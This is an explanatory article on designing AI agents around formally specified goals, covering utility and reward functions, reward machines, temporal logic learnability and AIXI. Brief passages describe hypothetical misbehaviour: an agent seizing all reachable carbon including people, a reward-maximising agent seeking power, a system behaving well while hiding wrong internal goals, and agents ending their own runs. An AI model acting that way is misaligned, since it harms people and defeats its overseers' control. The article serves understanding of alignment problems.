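# Designing an AI agent to pursue a formally specified goal

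## What a formal goal is, and where it sits in an agent

A formally specified goal, or formal goal, is an objective that designers write as mathematics or code, so that nobody has to interpret it to decide what counts as success. Checkmate is a formal goal because a short program can determine whether any chess position meets it. "Keep the customers happy" is not a formal goal until somebody chooses a specific recorded figure to measure happiness. Formal goals are usually written as reward functions, utility functions or logical formulas.

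Even when a goal is written down exactly, the formula may fail to capture the intended goal, meaning what the designers want, and a machine they build around the formula may pursue a goal other than the one it specifies. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) distinguishes the problem of creating an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given from the problem of formally specifying beneficial goals.

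### The parts of an agent

An agent is a system that receives observations and produces actions. Its environment is whatever those actions can affect and those observations come from. A robot arm's observations might be camera images and joint angles, and its actions might be motor commands. At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and then receives an observation $o_t$. The history $h_t = a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 \dots a_t o_t$ is the sequence so far. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes after each history. Two machines with the same policy behave identically when they receive the same observations, even if they work differently inside.

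A utility function $U$ assigns a number to each possible history (in some designs, to each state of the world), with higher numbers being better. A reward is a number that the agent receives at each step, and designers who use rewards build or train the agent to make the sum of its rewards large. Since this sum gives a number for each history, rewards are one way to supply a utility function. In the standard set-up, however, the agent receives rewards from outside, along with its observations, whereas an agent with a utility function can apply it to histories that have not happened.

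To do that, the agent needs a world model, the part that predicts what will follow from its actions. Write $P(h \mid h_{t-1}, a)$ for the probability that the model gives to a complete history $h$ if the agent, after the history $h_{t-1}$, now takes action $a$. The expected-utility rule for choosing an action is then

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{h} P(h \mid h_{t-1}, a)\, U(h).$$

For each available action, the agent multiplies the utility of every complete history that might follow by that history's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total. Complete histories include the agent's own later actions, so the model has to predict those too, usually on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing by the same rule.

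Suppose utility is grams of diamond, and an agent can use a press that yields 3 grams for certain or a reactor that yields 10 grams with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The expected utilities are 3 and 4, so an agent that maximizes expected utility uses the reactor. If the probability were 0.2, the reactor's expected utility would be 2, and an agent with the same goal would use the press. What the agent does depends on its world model as much as on its goal, which is why Soares and Fallenstein deny that a utility function is a full specification. A designer must also specify which possible worlds the model includes, how much weight each one gets, and how to score a given world model by the goal. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, is the best-known attempt to specify all three.

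### Three things people call an agent's goal

When people say that a system has a goal, they may mean that it stores the goal as a formula in memory and evaluates it to choose actions. An engineer who edits that formula changes the system's behaviour at once. People may also mean the goal used to train the system. Engineers adjust a neural network's parameters until it scores well on an objective, and can then run the network without the objective anywhere in it.

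The goal may also exist only in an onlooker's description. People say a thermostat is trying to keep a room warm, whether or not anything inside it reflects that intention. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) opens its study of language models with this example. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for this way of explaining a system by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

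Arguments about AI often switch between these meanings, most commonly from the ascribed goal to the computed one. The switch is tempting because a goal can be ascribed to any agent. Daniel Dewey proved this in an early version of *Learning What to Value* (2011). For any agent $A$, let $A(h)$ be the action it takes after history $h$. Define a utility function $U_A$ that equals 1 for a history in which every action is the one $A$ would have taken at that point, and 0 for every other history. An expected-utility maximiser with $U_A as its goal copies $A$ at every step, because doing what $A$ would do keeps a utility of 1 possible, while any other action guarantees 0. The proof requires only that $A$ has a policy, so it covers a chess champion, a robot that paces back and forth, and a thermostat.

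Using rewards instead of utilities over histories does not help. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) proves a similar result for Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. For any such process and any policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. One such function penalizes every action the policy never takes. If the policy is deterministic, this reward function makes it the only optimal policy.

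Dewey's maximiser must work out what $A$ would do before it can tell which action earns the 1, so the utility only labels a decision already made. The proof still holds, because it concerns only behaviour. But knowing that a machine maximises some utility function or other doesn't rule out anything it might do next, since predicting anything from $U_A$ requires already knowing $A$. An argument that utility maximisers will behave in some particular way therefore needs a further premise, for instance that the utility function is simple, or that it concerns things in the world and not the agent's own actions.

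Ascribing a goal to an agent becomes somewhat informative again if the observer chooses a particular utility function beforehand. MacDermott and colleagues use this idea to measure goal-directedness in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Suppose the utility is +1 if an agent obtains a piece of cheese and −1 otherwise. For each level of success, the method takes the most random policy that attains it, which gives a family of policies ranging from hopeless to perfect at getting cheese. The agent counts as directed at cheese to the extent that the best-fitting policy in the family predicts its actions better than random guessing. The family includes all levels of competence so that a clumsy agent can score above zero. An agent that always avoids cheese can score as high as one that always gets it, though MacDermott and colleagues note that a change of sign would fix this.

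Researchers disagree about how much such a score establishes. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness is only the fit between a formal model and the system it models, not an objective property. A tennis player who wins may have aimed to win, to win by some margin, or to win within some number of minutes, and the match may look the same in each case. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) leans the other way, using Dennett's criterion that if we cannot explain a system well without ascribing agency to it, we have good evidence that it really is an agent. A designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because on either view an ascribed goal is only as useful as the predictions it yields, and the designer most needs predictions about situations that nobody has yet observed.

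Even in situations that people observe, an agent's goal can be hard to infer from its behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate to a goal square on a grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The runs are consistent both with a model that aims only to reach the square but is somewhat incompetent, and with one that has a mixed goal in which keys also count for something. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with the wrong internal goals could behave well because good behaviour serves those goals for the time being. They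 conclude that one has to examine the system's internals as well as its behaviour.

Sen Sharma and colleagues examined the internals of a 32-billion-parameter coding model as it carried out a list of sub-tasks, such as checking whether a word is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads (the components that move information from one position in the text to another) whose combined output encodes the next sub-task. A probe on these heads could describe that sub-task more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write the relevant code. When the researchers transplanted the encoding from a Python program into a C++ program, the model wrote the same operation in C++ in up to 96% of cases. They propose that the model stays on course by frequently re-reading the task in the prompt, comparing it with the code so far, and pursuing what remains, rather than by carrying a goal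 forward from token to token.

This is fair evidence that the machine computes with a goal, though the model does not depend on the 122 heads alone. When the researchers blinded those heads to the task, performance stayed largely intact, and it fell sharply only when they blinded 250. The goal came from the prompt, in ordinary English, so it was neither a formal goal nor the objective on which engineers had trained the network.

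### Explicit planners and trained policies

A designer can use a formal goal while the agent runs or beforehand, in training. An explicit planner, also called a direct optimiser, compares possible plans as it runs by computing their scores under the goal. A trained policy, or amortised optimiser, is a network that maps each situation more or less directly to a response. The word "amortised" is borrowed from bookkeeping because training takes a lot of computation once, after which each decision takes little.

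Chess has examples of both. The idealised planner lays out every legal move from the present position, every reply, and so on to the end of the game. It marks the final positions as won, drawn or lost, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. Soares and Fallenstein point out that nobody can build the full tree of moves, but that the ideas of trees and backtracking make it possible to understand practical chess programs. Stockfish 16, a leading engine, searches part of the tree and uses a small neural network to estimate the value of the positions where it stops.

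In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of this a network could learn. They took 10 million human games, used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, and trained a network of 270 million parameters on the resulting 15 billion estimates. To play, the program uses the network to estimate the value of each legal move and picks the highest. It does not search beyond that move, so any foresight it has comes from the searches Stockfish ran to produce the training data. The program reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorisation cannot explain this, since nearly every game soon reaches a position absent from the training data.

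It remained weaker than the version of Stockfish that had supplied the estimates, rating 2299 against 2711 in a tournament among programs. Its most instructive weakness appeared in won positions. The researchers had recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so a mate in three moves and a mate in five looked equally good. Because the program had no plan and no memory of its last move, it could keep switching between winning lines, and it sometimes drew or lost as a result. To remedy this, the researchers used Stockfish whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%.

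Many strong programs combine the methods. Leela Chess Zero uses a trained network to guide a search. With 400 simulated continuations per move, its rating in the same tournament was 2858, compared with 2418 when it used only the network's position values.

The difference matters for formal goals because an explicit planner uses the formula to choose each move, while a trained policy was shaped by it only during training. If someone changes the planner's goal, say from winning to losing, its next move will serve the new goal, even in a position unlike any before. More computing power also makes the planner better at achieving whatever the formula specifies, including any mistakes in it. A trained policy keeps the habits it learned from its old objective until somebody retrains it. Its behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on how the network generalises, and it may competently pursue a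 goal other than the one that training rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a deep network might learn to run something like a search across its own layers, as Ruoss and colleagues suggest. In their tests, deeper networks of the same total size played better, but the gain levelled off at around 16 layers. This result is compatible with a little internal search but does not demonstrate it.

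### An agent told to make diamond

For comparing designs it helps to have one goal that is simple to state and hard to quarrel with. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, proposes making as much diamond as possible. It defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and counts the atom as diamond while it has covalent bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a complete history of the universe is the total time that all carbon atoms spend in that condition, with time measured along each atom's own path as relativity requires. Roughly,

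$$U(h) = \sum_{i} \big(\text{time that carbon atom } i \text{ spends bonded to exactly four others}\big),$$

so that more atoms score higher, and so do atoms that stay diamond for longer. The problem is to describe a program that would bring about an immense amount of diamond if it ran on a physical computer as large as one likes.

Diamond was chosen as the example goal because it avoids the complexity of human values, which could otherwise be blamed for any failure to specify the goal. According to Arbital, the problem is still extremely hard, even with unlimited computing power. The agent has to find carbon atoms in a world model that its designers did not write. It is also part of the physical world it reasons about, and any other agents it may build have to share its goal.

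The formal goal may not match the intended one. According to Arbital, the definition's highest-scoring outcomes should contain only what we would recognise as diamond. Taken literally, Arbital's own formula is a little loose, because each interior atom in lonsdaleite, a hexagonal form of carbon found in some meteorites, also has four carbon neighbours. A tighter clause about the crystal lattice could exclude lonsdaleite. The mismatch is worse if the designers are a company that wants gemstones to sell. The formula gives no weight to anything except diamond, and forests and people contain carbon. More resources help with nearly any goal, as Soares and Fallenstein observe, so a capable agent that pursued this formula faithfully would have reason to take all the carbon it could reach.

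An agent might fail to pursue its formal goal. An explicit planner might have the right formula but apply it to the wrong objects in its world model. A network rewarded in training for making diamond might pursue anything hard and shiny once it leaves the laboratory. Correcting the formula would help with neither failure, and making the agent more faithful to its formula would make things worse for the gem company.

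## Languages for writing a goal: rewards, utilities and temporal logic

Most designers write a learning agent's goal as a reward. The standard methods of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, need no other statement of the goal. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives over time.

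*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) turns this slogan into a theorem about which preferences a sum of rewards can represent.

### Five axioms

Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a ranking of gambles, which are probability distributions over finite histories. Their first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory in the 1940s.

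Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the goal either ranks one above the other or ranks them equally. This rules out, for example, a goal that includes both justice and mercy but doesn't specify how to compare them. Transitivity requires that if $A$ ranks above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, then $A$ ranks above $C$, which rules out circular preferences.

Independence requires that an agent's preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed with the same chance of the same third outcome. If an agent prefers an apple to a banana, it must prefer a coin flip that gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. This rules out goals that put a limit on an average. Suppose a designer wants as much diamond as possible, with an expected number of furnace failures no higher than one. Plan $A$ yields 2 grams and one failure.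 Plan $B$ yields 10 grams and two failures, which breaks the limit, so $A$ ranks higher. Suppose instead that a coin flip decides whether the chosen plan runs or the furnace stays off. The mixture with $A$ then has an expected yield of 1 gram and half a failure, and the mixture with $B$ has 5 grams and one failure. Both respect the limit, so the mixture with $B$ ranks higher, which violates independence. Engineers often formulate problems with such goals as constrained Markov decision processes.

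Continuity requires that if $A$ ranks above $B$ and $B$ above $C$, some gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$. This rules out goals with absolute priorities, which researchers call lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order. Suppose the designer wants the lowest possible chance of injury and considers the amount of diamond only to break ties. Let $A$ be 10 grams of diamond with nobody hurt, $B$ be 3 grams with nobody hurt, and $C$ be an injury. Any chance of $C$ makes the gamble worse than $B$, and with no chance of $C$ the gamble is just $A$, which is better than $B$, so no gamble between $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

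Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when they match the expected value of some utility function $u$. A designer could then reward the agent at each step by the change in the utility of its history. These rewards would add up to $u$, but computing them might require remembering the whole history. Reinforcement learning normally uses Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step, and Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom to obtain them.

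They call it temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t \cdot A$ be the gamble in which the step $t$ happens first and $A$ follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires each step $t$ to have a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 such that, for every $A$ and $B$,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

An earlier step may therefore shrink the difference in value between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. The axiom rules out goals in which what has already happened changes what the agent should want next. A diner who wants soup exactly once has such a goal, because after the first bowl, having another is worse than not having one.

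The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma$ with

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Applying this equation repeatedly turns the utility of a history into a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the discounts of the steps before it. Sutton's hypothesis thus holds for goals that satisfy the axioms and fails for the rest. People often violate the first four axioms, as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal differs from how people behave in pursuing it. This explains violations that are mistakes, but not the limit on furnace failures, which an engineer might impose deliberately.

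Even when a reward can express a goal, a small addition to it may accidentally change the goal. Designers often add rewards for progress so that the agent has something to learn from before its first success. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself whenever she beats the previous day's time. If she loses no reward for slowing down, her best strategy is to keep slowing down and improving again indefinitely. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that extra rewards preserve the best behaviour when they are differences in a "potential", a score attached to each state. Under such a scheme, slowing down would cancel the reward the runner gets for speeding up.

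### A task that Markov rewards cannot express

Suppose a robot takes rough diamonds, one at a time, to station 1 and then station 2. At each station it uses either a coarse or a fine grinding wheel, and its choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The designer wants every stone to get one coarse and one fine grinding, in either order. Of the four policies that treat every stone the same way, CF (coarse, then fine) and FC are acceptable, and CC and FF are not.

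No reward that depends only on the station and the wheel can express this preference. Write $r_1(C)$ for the reward for using the coarse wheel at station 1, and so on. For each stone, the policies earn

$$V(CF) = r_1(C) + r_2(F), \qquad V(FC) = r_1(F) + r_2(C),$$
$$V(CC) = r_1(C) + r_2(C), \qquad V(FF) = r_1(F) + r_2(F).$$

Adding each line shows that $V(CF) + V(FC) = V(CC) + V(FF)$, since both sums contain the same four rewards. Both acceptable policies therefore can't beat both unacceptable ones, because that would make the left side larger. Discounting doesn't change this, because it only multiplies the rewards at each station by a fixed weight. Abel, Dabney and colleagues introduced a task with this structure in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) and likened it to the logical function XOR. Another of their examples is a robot on a grid that may go in any direction as long as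 it always goes in the same one.

This is compatible with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that, for any policy, some reward makes it optimal. A designer can easily reward CF alone by rewarding the coarse wheel at station 1 and the fine wheel at station 2. The difficulty arises when two policies are both acceptable but combining half of one with half of the other is not.

Inexpressible tasks also occur outside hand-made examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether any Markov reward gave every acceptable policy a higher value than all the others. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no such reward, and the share of tasks that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The check is quick. A policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the task can be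 written as linear inequalities, and a standard algorithm either finds a reward that satisfies them or shows that none exists. However, the designer must know the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### Adding memory to the reward

We can express the grinding task if the reward can depend on which wheel the robot used at station 1. A reward machine stores this information. It is a finite-state machine that reads a description of each step, moves between internal states, and outputs a reward with each transition. The following machine has four states.

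| Machine state | What it records | If the robot uses coarse | If the robot uses fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A new stone is due | Go to Coarse, pay 0 | Go to Fine, pay 0 |
| Coarse | Station 1 used the coarse wheel | Go to Start, pay 0 | Go to Done, pay 1 |
| Fine | Station 1 used the fine wheel | Go to Done, pay 1 | Go to Start, pay 0 |
| Done | The last stone got one of each | Go to Coarse, pay 0 | Go to Fine, pay 0 |

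CF and FC now earn 1 for each stone, while CC and FF earn nothing. The robot can follow CF or FC without a memory, but distinguishing them from CC and FF requires a reward with memory.

To use ordinary learning methods, the designer treats the station and the machine state together as the state of a larger environment. The reward then depends only on the current state and action, as those methods require. *Rewarding Behaviors*, an early paper on this idea, gave an algorithm that converts history-dependent rewards into an equivalent Markov problem. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the construction to several agents with separate goals and proves that it preserves their payoffs and equilibria.

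Memory makes the problem larger. Ten separate requirements, each with a four-state machine, could need about a million combined memory states. But Toro Icarte and Klassen (2020) found in *Reward Machines* that the machine's structure can speed up learning. An agent with access to the machine can work out what a single experience would have earned in each machine state, and so learn about several stages of a task at once.

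A machine with finitely many states cannot express the goal "take any number of tools and then return exactly that many", because it can only count up to a fixed limit. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) addresses goals of this kind, where rewards depend on the whole history. Other researchers have proposed reward machines that use counters, numbers or a stack for memory, and *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) cites several of them.

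Extra memory is not enough to express some goals as rewards. Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its goal includes a heavy enough penalty for variance, it should choose whichever number brings the total to 1. They point out that remembering the first number lets a reward express this behaviour. The penalty still conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose a plan's score is its expected grams of diamond minus the variance. Getting 4 grams for certain scores 4, and getting nothing for certain scores 0. A coin flip between 4 grams and nothing has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, which is worse than getting nothing. Mixing each of the two certain options with a half chance of nothing therefore reverses their order, and no expected sum of rewards can reproduce that ranking, even if the reward depends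 on the full history.

### "Always" and "eventually"

Temporal logic lets a designer describe acceptable histories directly, without choosing numbers. Computer scientists originally used linear temporal logic (LTL) to specify how a system should behave, so that they could verify that it did. An LTL formula combines statements about a single moment using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators: $\mathsf{G}$ (always), $\mathsf{F}$ (eventually), $\mathsf{X}$ (at the next step) and $\mathsf{U}$ (until).

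Let $B$ be "the furnace is too hot" and $A$ be "there is a finished diamond". The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\neg B$, "always avoid $B$", is true of an endless history if $B$ is false at every step. The formula $\mathsf{F}\,A$, "eventually reach $A$", is true if $A$ holds at one step or more. A designer who wants both writes $\mathsf{G}\,\neg B \wedge \mathsf{F}\,A$. Operators can also be nested, as in $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\textit{up}$, which is true if a pendulum is eventually up and stays up from then on. The agent's objective is to maximise the probability that the formula is true.

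The letters $A$ and $B$ have no meaning until the designer supplies a labelling function, which is code that determines whether each holds in a given state. For a diamond goal, that code would have to recognise diamond, and the logic doesn't specify how to do this.

A single hot moment proves $\mathsf{G}\,\neg B$ false, but no finite run of safe moments proves it true. Conversely, a single diamond proves $\mathsf{F}\,A$ true, but no finite wait proves it false. According to the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), reward machines cannot fully express such goals because they are equivalent to regular expressions and cannot specify properties of infinite sequences. A reward machine could give a reward of 1 for reaching $A$, but the discounted sum of rewards would also depend on how soon that happens. Suppose one plan reaches $A$ at the first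 step with probability 0.5 and otherwise never, and another certainly reaches it at step 100. The second plan is more likely to satisfy $\mathsf{F}\,A$, but with a discount of 0.9 per step, it is worth less than a ten-thousandth of the first.

### Why finite experience is not enough

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this indifference to delay makes most LTL goals impossible to learn with a guarantee. The guarantee is the standard one from learning theory, "probably approximately correct". The designer picks a margin $\epsilon$ and a failure rate $\delta$. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the agent must end up with a policy whose chance of success is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The limit on the number of samples can depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions, but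 not on the environment's transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know.

The example behind the proof has two possible worlds and three states. The agent starts in $g$, and its goal is to eventually reach $h$. In the first world, action 1 moves it to $h$ with probability $p$, and action 2 moves it to a dead end $q$ with probability $p$. Otherwise it stays in $g$. In the second world, the two actions swap roles. The right action reaches $h$ with probability 1 however small $p$ is, because the agent can keep trying forever, while the wrong action never reaches $h$.

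Until the agent sees a move out of $g$, the worlds look identical, and it can only guess. In $N$ tries the chance of seeing such a move is at most $1 - (1-p)^N$. If $p$ is one in a million, a thousand tries give a chance of about 0.1%. Yang and colleagues show that any algorithm with the guarantee needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

samples. With a failure rate of 10%, this comes to about 1,600 samples when $p$ is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million when it is one in a million. Since $p$ could be smaller still, no number fixed in advance is enough. The same two worlds defeat "never reach $q$".

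The theorem covers all of LTL. A formula is learnable with this guarantee if and only if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "Reach $A$ within 100 steps" meets this condition, but "eventually reach $A$" does not. Yang and colleagues also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the example, and the number of samples needed for reliable success rose steeply as $p$ fell.

The result describes the worst case, and designers can sometimes avoid it. If they know a minimum for the transition probabilities, the agent can calculate how long to explore. They can also accept a weaker guarantee, where the agent reports how far from optimal its policy might be, though it may have no useful bound to report. Or they can set a deadline or a discount, which changes the goal.

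The two worlds show why a discount works. If the agent receives a single reward of 1 on reaching $h$, with a discount of 0.99 per step and $p$ at one in a million, even the best policy has an expected value of only about 0.0001, because it will probably reach $h$ so late that the discounted reward is close to zero. An agent that guesses wrongly therefore loses almost nothing. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) generalized this reasoning in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*. They call an objective uniformly continuous if, for any margin $\epsilon$, there is a number of steps $H$ such that any two histories with the same first $H$ steps have scores within $\epsilon$ of each other. Every such objective is learnable with a guarantee, and so is the standard discounted reward-machine objective. Uniform continuity is sufficient for this guarantee but not necessary.

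### Utilities over whole histories

A utility function on histories can express anything the other notations can, since it may assign any number to any history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use such functions to extend AIXI beyond maximising rewards. They had to restrict the functions to continuous ones, in much the sense of Yang and colleagues, to guarantee that a best policy exists. Continuity here means that as more of a history unfolds, the range of utilities still possible narrows to a single value. This condition is unrelated to the continuity axiom, which is about probabilities.

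They show that otherwise there may be no best policy, even when the utility function assigns a definite number to every history. Their example is an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, that receives a reward only the first time it takes action 1. If that is at step $t$, the reward is $1 - 1/t$, with no discounting. Taking action 1 at step 2 earns 0.5, at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 100 earns 0.99, so whatever step the agent chooses, the next one is better. But if it always waits, it earns nothing, the same as taking action 1 at the first step.

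The function is discontinuous at the history in which the agent waits forever. That history is worth 0, but however long the agent has waited, it could still earn almost 1. With a continuous utility function, one can take policies whose values approach the highest possible value and select from them a sequence that agrees on longer and longer stretches of behaviour. The sequence converges to a limiting policy, and continuity ensures that this policy achieves the highest possible value. In the example, the limiting policy is to wait forever, and its value is 0 rather than 1. A discount of 0.9 per step would remove the problem, and the best time to act would then be step 4. Without a discount, an agent could still be designed to settle for a value within 0.01 of 1, and it would act at step 100.

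Both LTL formulas are discontinuous too. A history that never reaches $A$ scores 0 on $\mathsf{F}\,A$, but every finite prefix of it could also begin a history that scores 1. A best policy may still exist, as it does in both of Yang and colleagues' worlds.

A designer who uses whole-history utilities must also decide how to value histories that stop, because some hypotheses that AIXI considers predict only the beginning of a history. The designer may treat the stop as the agent's death and assign a utility to the part that happened. Wyeth and Hutter also consider treating it as ignorance about what follows and assuming the worst. This choice determines which action is better in their "perilous" environment. At each step, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50% chance of stopping the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is multiplied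 by $2^{-t}$, so always taking action 1 is worth 1. Always taking action 2 is worth 2/3 if a stop is treated as death. If a stop is treated as ignorance, always taking action 2 is worth 4/3, because even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step, the lowest this environment allows.

### What a richer language costs

Markov rewards remain the standard choice largely because they are easy to compute with. An agent can use dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it, so it never has to list whole histories. Abel and Ho compare about a dozen goal languages by what they can express and what computations they allow. In their comparison, lexicographic goals express more than Markov rewards but do not support dynamic programming. Reward-producing programs, which Davidson and colleagues studied in 2025, can express far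 more, including goals about time, but how easily an agent can compute with them depends on the program. The automated tests that engineers use to train coding models are programs of this sort. Some goals need only a small addition to the agent's state, such as the running total that Ávila Pires and colleagues used in 2025 for goals like keeping a total within a given range.

The diamond goal doesn't need a rich language. Arbital's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend as diamond, so a designer could reward the agent at each step for the number of atoms that are diamond, if something could count them. This sum satisfies all five axioms, with a discount of 1, but it can still leave the agent without a best policy. Suppose a machine can gather one more tonne of carbon each year until it presses everything it has into permanent diamond. Bowling and colleagues rank one policy above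 another if its expected total eventually becomes higher and stays higher. By that rule, pressing after 51 years beats pressing after 50, because the extra tonne eventually makes up for the lost year. The same holds for every later year, so the machine should always wait, but a machine that always waits makes no diamond.

A limit on the carbon within reach would end the waiting, but that limit would be a fact about the world, not part of the goal. A discount of 1% a year would also end it, after about a century. An agent could optimise the discounted objective, but it would differ from Arbital's because a year of diamond a thousand years from now would count for about 1/23,000 as much as a year of diamond today.

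## Agents that plan directly against a written goal

An explicit planner works in a loop. Suppose a machine runs a diamond press and its formal goal is to make as many grams of diamond as possible. It uses its sensors to estimate the current state of the world, such as how hot the chamber is and how much carbon it holds. It then proposes several plans, each a sequence of settings for the heater and the ram. It predicts the outcome of each plan with its world model and scores each outcome against the goal. The machine carries out the first action of the best-scoring plan, reads its sensors again and starts over. Control engineers call this model-predictive control.

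The machine discards the rest of the plan because those steps depend on predictions that the next sensor reading may show to be wrong. If the chamber is cooler than the model predicted, the machine starts its next round of plans from the measured temperature.

Keeping the goal in one place lets a designer read it, test it on imagined outcomes before the agent acts, and replace it without rebuilding the rest. She can reuse the world model if it covers what the new goal depends on, because facts such as how carbon behaves under pressure don't change with the goal. But a model that has learned only from pure carbon will predict badly if the new goal is to make blue diamonds, which get their colour from boron.

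### AIXI

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is this loop with unlimited computing power. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent that knows exactly how its environment responds. If the numbers of actions, observations and steps are finite, a program can try every possible behaviour and keep the one that collects the most reward. Hutter regards this case as trivial. The problem is hard because a real agent doesn't know how its environment will respond.

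AIXI's answer is to consider every program that could be producing its observations. Let $U$ be a universal machine, meaning one that can run any program. Given a program $q$ and the agent's actions, $U$ prints a sequence of observations and rewards. Let $\ell(q)$ be the length of $q$ in bits and $m$ the last step of the agent's life. At step $t$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_t+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

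The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print a given complete sequence of observations and rewards. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler explanations count for more. AIXI learns only by discarding programs that contradict what it has already seen. The bracketed term is the reward still to come. The alternating maxima and sums work backwards from the end of the agent's life, taking the best action at each of the agent's choices and averaging over the environment's possible responses.

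Suppose only two programs remain and AIXI has one step left. A 100-bit program predicts that a red switch gives a reward of 1 and a green switch gives nothing. A 103-bit program predicts that green gives 10 and red gives nothing. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The expected reward is about 0.89 for red and 1.11 for green, so AIXI presses green although it will probably get nothing. With more steps left, information also has value. Suppose instead that red gives 1 under both programs, while green gives 5 under the longer program and nothing under the shorter. With one step left, AIXI presses red, because the expected reward for green is only about 0.56. With ten steps left, it tries green first, since it can stay with green if that gives 5 and switch to red if it doesn't. This plan has an expected total reward of about 13.6, against 10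 for pressing red throughout. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, point out that AIXI therefore needs no separate bonus for exploring. It explores when it expects the information to increase its total reward, and stops once it has learned enough.

The mixture also covers random environments, since they can be treated as mixtures of deterministic ones. If a computer could in principle simulate every physical process, the mixture includes the real world, with its people and animals.

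The original AIXI maximises a reward that arrives from outside. In the version with a general utility function, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility $u$ of the whole history, which has to be continuous to guarantee a best policy:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\;\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\,[u(h)].$$

Here $\nu$ ranges over the environments in the mixture, $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes $\nu$, and the expectation is the average utility of the histories that policy $\pi$ would produce in $\nu$. Part of the motive for this approach is safety. An agent that maximises reward may seek power to secure its reward, no matter what rewards its makers give it, and a designer might prefer a goal that she can specify and replace herself.

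She still has to be careful about histories that end early. Suppose she subtracts a point for every gram of scrap and never awards any points. If the end of a history counts as death, with no further points lost, the agent does best by ending its history as soon as possible. Martin and colleagues studied such suicidal agents in 2016. Assuming the worst about what follows an ending removes this incentive. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for a suitable utility function, it also lets a program approximate a policy's value from below, which is generally impossible when endings count as death and rewards can be negative.

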